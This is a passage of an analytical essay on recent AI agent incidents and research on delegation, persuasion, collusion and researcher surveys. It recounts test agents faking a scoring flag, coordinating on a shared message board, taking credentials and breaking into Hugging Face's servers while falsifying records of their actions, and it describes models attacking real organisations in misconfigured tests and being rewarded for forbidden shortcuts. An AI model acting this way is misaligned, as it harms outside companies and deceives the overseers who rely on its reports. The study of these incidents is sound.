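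Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another agent vetoed this because it would involve manipulating a real person. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the one that had found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

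The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

A model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to why it acts. But these agents put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their actions and did not seem to try to change the records of their reasoning, so the reasoning is somewhat better evidence than it would be if they had been trying to hide it.

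### Separating the causes

A missing limit explains little of the Hugging Face attack, because the instructions were clear and the agents repeatedly acknowledged them. The agents were wrong about how they would be scored. If they had known that OpenAI checked only the flag, they would still have cheated, but they would have had much less reason to attack another company. A more accurate prediction of the scoring would probably have reduced the harm.

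There is good evidence for a misdirected objective. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to set the time on a social media post, which the site didn't allow. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during one training run.

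OpenAI had also trained the model to keep going, and found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. Persistence helps when a task is hard but possible, but on an impossible task it gives an agent more time to exhaust the permitted methods and try others.

Imitation probably contributed too. About 20% of the agents on the message board were involved in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose to over 90%. But this news also made the attack look more promising, so even an agent indifferent to its peers would have had a reason to join. Most of the agents were also copies of one model, and copies given similar tasks can make the same choice without influencing each other. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some agents that the attack worked but not that others had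 joined. Wijk and colleagues couldn't experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

Human error made all of this possible. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and a shared service they could communicate through, and it had several warnings. In May, agents in training had used the same service to leave messages and get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI installed a fresh copy, added some restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. Its report says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages.

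A mistake in a task's set-up can also give an agent a misdirected objective. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which required online files although OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. The agent tried and failed to break into the package service to reach the files. If such an attempt succeeds and earns a reward, training makes the behaviour more likely, and the model may keep doing it after engineers fix the task.

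Better instructions would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. This is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose that one agent in 10 would attack an outside company, and that better instructions reduce this to one in 1,000. If 1,200 agents decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still

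$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200} \approx 70\%.$$

If that agent can tell the others how it got in, the later decisions are no longer independent.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its hacking tests in which Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

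The prompts told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the prompts also set no limit on where the models could look. In the first incident, which covered four runs, a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, attacked it and took some of its credentials. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which was in April.

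Human error and a missing limit explain much more here than they do at Hugging Face. A model that believed the prompt would have thought the real company was part of the exercise. Imitation isn't needed to explain the first incident either, because the matching names were enough to lead the model to the wrong target.

A misdirected objective may still have played a part. A model that has no internet access shouldn't be able to reach a real company's website, so signs that the company was real were also signs that the prompt was wrong. A careful human tester who noticed them would have stopped and asked. How much blame the model deserves depends on what it noticed before it attacked, and a model that had learned from reward to value results over caution would have less reason to look for those signs.

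### Why the number of incidents is hard to interpret

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but most of those runs probably never gave the model an opportunity to attack a real organisation. If only 40 runs gave it the kind of opportunity it had in the first incident, and it attacked in four of them, its rate of attacking when it had the opportunity would be 10%. To calculate the real rate, we would need to know how many runs offered the opportunity.

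Seven hundred agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, but they shared a message board and nearly all ran on the same model, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. If the first agent hadn't found a way to leave messages, perhaps none would have taken part.

We can't infer a trend from the disclosures either. Anthropic's earliest intrusion happened in April, but the company found it only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log incidents systematically. Until they do, a longer list could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more agents, or that people are searching harder.

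Even a thorough investigation of one incident may leave out the wider pattern. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and their agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

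### Instrumental goals or distorted intelligence

The Hugging Face attack looks in some ways like instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks sought the same things, including credentials, internet access and control of other machines, because these could help with almost any of the tasks.

The resemblance is weaker than it seems, because the agents' goals were much more alike than the ones Bostrom had in mind. The agents had different programs to attack, but nearly all of them were trying to fool the same scorer, and most had been through the same training.

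Several agents risked or gave up their own runs to get information for the group, which fits Bostrom's point that programs with copies may have less reason to preserve themselves. But these agents could also lose the chance to complete their own tasks. Some reasoned that they had little to lose because they had already seen the flag and mistakenly believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* that the problem is distorted intelligence rather than too much of it. Developers train models to do well on narrow measures, such as user approval, task completion and test scores, and the models learn to cheat, conceal things and sound overconfident. He compares them to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, and rejects the comparison with a supercar that wants to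 take the wheel from its driver. As support, he notes that Anthropic itself attributed its breaches to "recklessness", or a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

OpenAI's findings about training support his main point. The model had earned rewards in training for getting results by forbidden means, and it later used such means on a larger scale. He can explain this without assuming that the model had a hidden ambition, and neither investigation found evidence of one.

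He also suspects that each round of training on a new measure may distort the whole model, leaving a "brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. The agents at Hugging Face don't fit this description well. They divided up the work, developed rules for settling conflicts and began signing messages to prevent impersonation, all without instructions from a person. They made many mistakes and sometimes got in each other's way, but they still broke into a company's systems.

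His remedies also have problems here. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that specialise in narrow tasks. ExploitGym was already a narrow set of tasks, and OpenAI's measure was about as simple as possible. It checked only whether the agent had the right flag, and the agents learned to fake the flag within hours. A specialised legal model might be safer because it would know less about hacking, but a company can't limit a model's knowledge of hacking when it is testing the model's hacking skills.

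The two interpretations are largely compatible. Acemoglu explains where a bad objective might come from, while instrumental convergence concerns what a capable agent would do once it had one. They differ more over whether better training and monitoring would be enough. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that well-trained, well-monitored models would escape human control. Researchers could test his diagnosis by training an equally capable model without the rewards for cheating and giving it the same impossible tasks. His diagnosis would be much stronger if the model stopped and reported the problem, but if it still looked for credentials, its behavior would need an explanation beyond those rewards.

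Even that test would be weak evidence about a superintelligent agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. An agent better at prediction might have realised that it could simply submit the flag, and left Hugging Face alone. If it had a reason to break in, it might have done so without setting off an alert or writing down reasoning that an investigator could use.

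## What happens to human decisions when AI systems make or shape them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without authorisation, but people also hand decisions to AI systems on purpose. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) lists investing, hiring and firing among the decisions people already delegate. Some researchers think people could lose most of their influence over their own societies through a long series of sensible choices to delegate, even if every system stayed within its instructions.

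### From one delegated decision to a whole industry

Suppose an insurance company lets an AI system settle claims. The system is cheaper and faster than the staff, so the company cuts its premiums and attracts customers. A rival of the same size has people settle every claim and grows more slowly. If the first company grows 5% a year faster, after 20 years it will be about 2.7 times as large as the rival and have 73% of their combined business. The AI system will then settle most of the two companies' claims, even though the rival still has people settle all of its own.

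The company has to give the system targets, and it chooses a low cost per claim and few successful appeals. Its staff had the same targets, but they also did things that no target covered, such as giving a widow extra time to find her husband's papers. The system has no reason to do such things unless they help it meet the targets, and a strong optimiser tends to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out.

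Claimants now matter to the system only because they can raise its score by accepting a low offer or lower it by appealing. If the system predicts that a friendly message on a Friday evening will discourage appeals, it will send one, and it doesn't need to dislike anybody to do so.

A manager is supposed to catch such problems, but the system settles a million claims a year and she has time to read 1,000 of them. If it treats one claim in 100 unfairly, her sample will almost certainly include some of those. If it treats one in 10,000 unfairly, that is still 100 people a year, but the chance that she will see even one of their claims is only

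$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The manager also has to recognise unfairness. People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves, as when a homeowner finds out whether a new roof leaks. A decision is harder to check when its effects take years to appear, or when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The manager may have to use another AI system to check the first.

By the time the company has doubts, going back to human staff may be expensive. Its experienced employees have left, young people have stopped training for the job, and its premiums are too low to cover human salaries.

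Any of these steps could fail. Customers might pay extra to deal with a person. The company could add courtesy to the system's targets, or a regulator could require every insurer to employ reviewers, so that none would lose business by employing them. People can resist the pressure this argument describes, but resisting costs each company money, and it costs a company the most when its competitors don't resist too.

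### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this argument to whole societies. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

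A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

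They also argue that attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. Suppose AI systems do most of the work, and the government taxes their owners and pays everybody an income. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government later cuts the payments, citizens can't threaten to strike.

In a mild outcome, people could be richer than today but have little say in where the economy goes. In a severe one, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires an AI system that seeks power for instrumental reasons or has a misdirected objective, since each system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

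*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. But chip factories and power stations need stable governments, and most companies need customers with money. If millions of households lost their incomes, a political crisis could follow while people still had the power to respond to it.

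However, the warning might come late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in the transition and collapse only shortly before AI can do every job. In that case, people would have the least reason to object early on, when objecting would work best.

Another objection is that people could live on their shares in AI companies and keep control as owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. Owners can therefore lose power when technology changes quickly, though the aristocrats lost it to other people, which is much less alarming than losing it to AI systems.

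Perhaps the best objection is that capable AI systems could help people avoid this outcome. A well-designed adviser might warn the insurer's owner about where the industry was going. She would still have to match her competitors' prices, so a warning alone wouldn't help. But a very capable adviser might also be good at negotiating an agreement between the companies or drafting a law that bound them all. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but they don't say that such a plan is impossible.

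Their evidence consists of history and reasoning about incentives, so we can't use it to estimate how likely the outcome is. They recommend tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### The case for delegating

The alternative to an AI decision is usually a human one, and human decisions are often poor. Suppose officials reject 8% of valid disability claims, and an AI system would reject only 3%. With the AI system, 5,000 more out of every 100,000 people with valid claims would get the money they are owed. A rule that a person must always decide would deny them that money, and its supporters should be able to justify this to them.

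People are also inconsistent. If one official approves 60% of a set of claims and another would approve 40% of the same set, then for at least a fifth of the claimants the result depends on which official decides. A single system can apply the same standard to all of them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

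Having to state a target can be an advantage too. The unstated values that officials apply include prejudice as well as kindness, and neither affects decisions when a system follows only the written target. Campaigners can read the target, argue about it and get it changed. The change then applies to every later decision, whereas changing the habits of several thousand officials takes much longer.

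This works only for objectives that people can read. If the system learned its objective from past cases, the written target may not describe what it pursues. Consistency can also hurt a minority. The 3% of people whom the system wrongly rejects might all have the same rare illness. The system would then reject them every time, whereas some would have found a sympathetic human official.

A superintelligent agent would presumably make better forecasts and fewer errors than any present system, so the benefits of delegating to it could be very large. Those benefits would also lead the first insurer's rivals to delegate too, whereas competition would discourage companies from using AI systems that made bad decisions.

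### Asking for a result without asking how

Köbis and colleagues tested whether delegation makes people less honest. In their first experiment, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and received between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total and ten sixes earned 60, so lying could add at most 25 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

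| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to specify the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 for every 1, while people who used the dial only had to set it for more profit and the program determined which numbers to change. In a second experiment, roughly 600 of the 801 participants could either use a program or report the rolls themselves. About half of those 600 used the program, and their results were very similar.

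The 15% figure may exaggerate how many people meant to cheat. Köbis and colleagues counted every setting except full accuracy as cheating, and someone who set the dial one notch away might not have thought of it as lying. But the result held when the researchers changed the labels at the two ends of the dial.

The people who delegated to the program caused the harm. The program had almost no ability of its own and only adjusted randomly chosen numbers until they added up to the total set by the dial. But many more people asked for a dishonest result when the dial let them do so without describing a dishonest act.

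Later experiments also tested whether the agents complied. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English, some for a human agent and some for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the writers didn't request significantly more cheating from models than from people. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for outright cheating, even though complying would have earned them more. Language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-rolling task and about 60% in a tax-evasion task where the tax went to the Red Cross.

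This difference in compliance could matter a lot even if employers become no less honest. Suppose that 10 out of 100 employers ask their assistants to cheat. Human assistants who comply 30% of the time would cheat for three of them, while models that comply 95% of the time would cheat for nine or ten. Human reluctance was a safeguard that no employer had to request, like a soldier's ability to refuse an order.

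Instructions reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective one, placed at the end of each request, prohibited the model from misreporting the rolls. After a general reminder about honesty and fairness, three of the four models still usually cheated when asked. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are now old, and current models may refuse more often.

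Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game where a group suffers a loss unless its members together contribute enough. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people scored 0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour when responding to someone who had chosen to let a language model decide, and 0.55 when the model had taken over at random, which is not a significant difference. The die-rolling results may therefore depend on the combination of a private gain and a vague instruction.

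A vague instruction could allow much more when the agent is more capable. An owner who told a superintelligent agent to raise profits might benefit from dishonest methods she would never have thought of, and could truthfully say she hadn't asked for them. The agent would probably understand what she was hoping for. Whether it refused would depend on its goals, and an owner who wanted deniability might choose an agent that wouldn't refuse. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could see how agents had reported past die rolls preferred the dishonest agents.

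### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software can harm customers even when its owner doesn't ask it to do anything dishonest. Two petrol stations on the same road might each buy fuel at 140p a litre, sell 1,000 litres a day at 150p, and make £100 a day. If one cuts its price to 148p and attracts most of the other's customers, it might sell 1,800 litres and make £144. If the other then matches the cut, both go back to selling 1,000 litres and make £80.

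A price cut is therefore profitable as long as the rival is slow to react. If the rival takes a week, the first station makes an extra £308. If the rival's software reacts within minutes, the first station makes almost nothing extra, and both stations are soon worse off. A program that can predict this has a reason to leave the price at 150p. Drivers then pay the same price as if the owners had secretly agreed on it.

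*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which programs that learned by trial and error reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Whether those prices lasted depended on when the programs moved and what each could observe. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on language models also reached high prices without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

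Those were simulated markets, but Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect at real petrol stations in Germany. Stations don't announce when they start using pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software.

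The pattern suggests that competition weakened, because software that only predicted demand better should have helped isolated stations too. This conclusion is less certain than one from an experiment, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and the companies chose whether to adopt it.

The AI systems in these cases caused harm by being good at what their owners wanted, which was to make a profit. The harm fell on customers, who had been protected partly by the difficulty of keeping prices high without an illegal agreement. This is the best evidence here for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that societies already reward some outcomes that are bad for people and that AI systems may be better at collecting those rewards.

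The owners of an AI system are sometimes partly to blame for what it does. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program that engaged in unlawful price fixing. Its sellers had advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Landlords who bought it could seek higher rents without asking how the program would get them, much as participants did with the dial.

Customers could use their own AI agents to find cheaper sellers. However, *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. More capable shopping agents might have fewer biases. How customers fare would then depend on whether their agents were as good as the sellers', and some companies may be able to afford better agents than their customers can.

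### Simulated nuclear crises

In a crisis, a government may want an adviser that can forecast what its enemy will do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

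At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. When a model took a nuclear action, its opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

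GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75% when there was one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it unusually peaceful. Payne notes that each deadline was tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

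Much of this aggression probably came from the game's objective. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. Both sides could see the results of earlier turns, so they had evidence that escalation worked. The rules did impose some penalties, such as losses to both sides' forces, but the game had no population whose deaths would count against the winner.

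A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a leader who is losing on the last turn has no chance of winning if she holds back and a 30% chance if she uses nuclear weapons. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, escalation is worth 0.3 and restraint is worth nothing. Now suppose escalation also has a 5% chance of causing an all-out war, and she considers that ten times as bad as a win is good. Escalation is then worth

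$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 10 = -0.2,$$

so she should accept defeat. A real leader would probably think an all-out war far worse than that.

The models' training data all covered the horrors of nuclear war, so they could have given those horrors weight without being told to. GPT-5.2 did so to some extent, limiting its strikes to military targets. The others mostly discussed nuclear weapons as another way to win, so the game's objective can't fully explain the models' behavior. Skill at forecasting didn't produce restraint either. Claude made the most accurate predictions in games without a deadline and won the most games overall, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, more often than either of the others.

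Twenty-one games are too few to rank the models reliably, and Payne had no human players for comparison. But earlier studies had broadly similar results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simpler simulated conflicts. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

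Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so advice is the more realistic concern. A leader might ask a highly capable AI adviser how to win, and get an excellent answer, when she should have asked how to avoid a war. The adviser could be valuable for avoiding one, because it might notice when each side was mistaking the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack. In one game, Claude recognised this mutual misreading and became less aggressive. But a leader who couldn't follow the adviser's reasoning would have trouble telling whether its advice was aimed at winning a war or avoiding one.

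### Advisers who argue better than people

An adviser can shape a decision without the power to make it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI models and people were in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

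| Human persuaders | How much further the AI models moved opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

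The AI did lose its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to replies of roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it produced 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words. The limits also reduced its factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner had made more false claims.

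This agrees with earlier work by Hackenburg and other researchers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that they found factual detail contributed more to persuasion than personalising the message or using a larger model. A more capable adviser might therefore gain less from knowing its listener than people fear, although none of these experiments tested an adviser that knew its listener well.

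The AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21p compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to professional fundraisers increased it by 7p. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity.

The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation with a stranger is unlikely to change someone's politics for good, but an official who consults an adviser every day would not have months between conversations for the effect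 to fade.

In these experiments, the AI was persuasive because it was competent, and the researchers chose what it argued for. Whether such skill does harm depends on who sets the objective, because a charity and a swindler could use the same model. If the objective is misdirected, the system might argue for something that neither its owner nor its listener wants, and the listener could be the person responsible for checking the system.

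If the manager who reviews insurance claims asks the system why it rejected one and it gives her 37 factual statements, checking them at two minutes each would take her about an hour and a quarter. She is likely to accept most of them unchecked. The company could limit the system to a few short points so that she has time to check them, and the results for the slowed-down AI suggest that this would make it less persuasive. But the company adopted the system because it was fast, and it would have a reason to remove the limit if reviewing claims this way made its premiums higher than its rivals'.

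## What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys can measure how many AI researchers accept the arguments about superintelligent agents, but not whether the arguments are right. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

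| Wave | Venues covered | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | Over 15% | 49% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 68% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The waves are fairly easy to compare, because almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) match those of 2016 and 2022. Adding four venues in 2023 made little difference to the results, since researchers who had published in the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Most of the rise in the last column had occurred by the 2022 wave, before ChatGPT was released.

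### Answers to Russell's argument

AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument about mistaken objectives, including his warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is compared with others in AI.

In 2023, 41% of AI researchers surveyed called the alignment problem very important, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers are compatible, because a researcher who expects the danger in 20 years may doubt that anyone can do much about it yet.

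The 2022 answers showed the same pattern. In both years, respondents rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016. Portfolio's report on the fourth wave doesn't cover this question, so the comparison stops at 2023.

Some of the 54% who rated the problem at least very important may not believe that a superintelligent agent would push the variables its objective omits to extreme values. A researcher could give the same answer while thinking only of their own model that keeps cheating to pass tests. Respondents had also just read the case for worrying, and the figure might have been lower if they had read a summary of the objections too.

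### Wrong goals and power

In 2023, AI Impacts listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each one. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behavior, so many researchers who accept that objectives can go wrong seem to doubt that the resulting systems would seek power.

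However, it's hard to say what would count as seeking power. Less than three years after that survey, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. This widened the range of outcomes they could bring about, so it counts as gaining power in Tarsney's sense. A respondent who was thinking of power over governments could reasonably say that nothing like that has happened.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 46% and 43% of respondents thought that two scenarios involving powerful systems with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 83% for the spread of false information and 77% for the manipulation of public opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that people may rate a scenario as concerning because it's likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. False information may rank higher partly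 because deepfakes already exist.

Researchers may worry about a risk without considering it their main concern. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended response.

### Estimates of extinction

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that in early January 2024, headlines about the third wave reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was a median, and the answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the most general version of the question ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%.

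AI Impacts used three versions in 2023 and gave each respondent one of them at random.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Share who answered at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

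Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so answers to the second question should be no higher than answers to the first. The difference of four points could be due to chance. Even equal answers would mean either that respondents thought nearly all the danger came from loss of control, or that naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

For the general question, the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Opinions changed much less, with the mean rising only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few respondents move from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who answered at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, a small shift that took it past half.

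A separate question concerned the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of conference authors, found a median of 2%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

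None of these questions is specifically about a superintelligent agent. Machines could do every job better than people without pursuing goals of their own, and the disempowerment in the general question could happen gradually, through the kind of delegation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The estimates therefore cover several dangers, and we can't tell how much of the 10% comes from the risk of an agent with a misdirected objective.

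### Whether researchers know the arguments

Many researchers may have answered these surveys without having encountered the arguments before. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. About a tenth replied, and 111 people took part, two-thirds of them academics.

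Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results don't support that. All respondents had some knowledge of machine learning algorithms.

Even so, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". That resembles instrumental convergence, but Bostrom's agent needs no such drive, because it protects itself only as a means to its goal. Someone could accept his argument and still reject Field's statement because of the word "spontaneously", or agree with the statement because of how films portray AI.

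People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. They were also less likely to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (29%, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term). If 21% of the 111 people knew the term, that is about 23 people, and most of this gap would close if three of them had answered differently.

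Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry could come first. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, both knew the terms and worried more, so a handful of people could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and worry.

Field's survey included an experiment on whether reading a short passage changes people's opinions. Participants rated nine statements, read a passage chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate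 effect. People also learn much less from five minutes of reading than from studying a field. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the argument.

In the 2023 wave, by contrast, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Each side can therefore cite survey results suggesting that the other doesn't know enough.

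### Who answers

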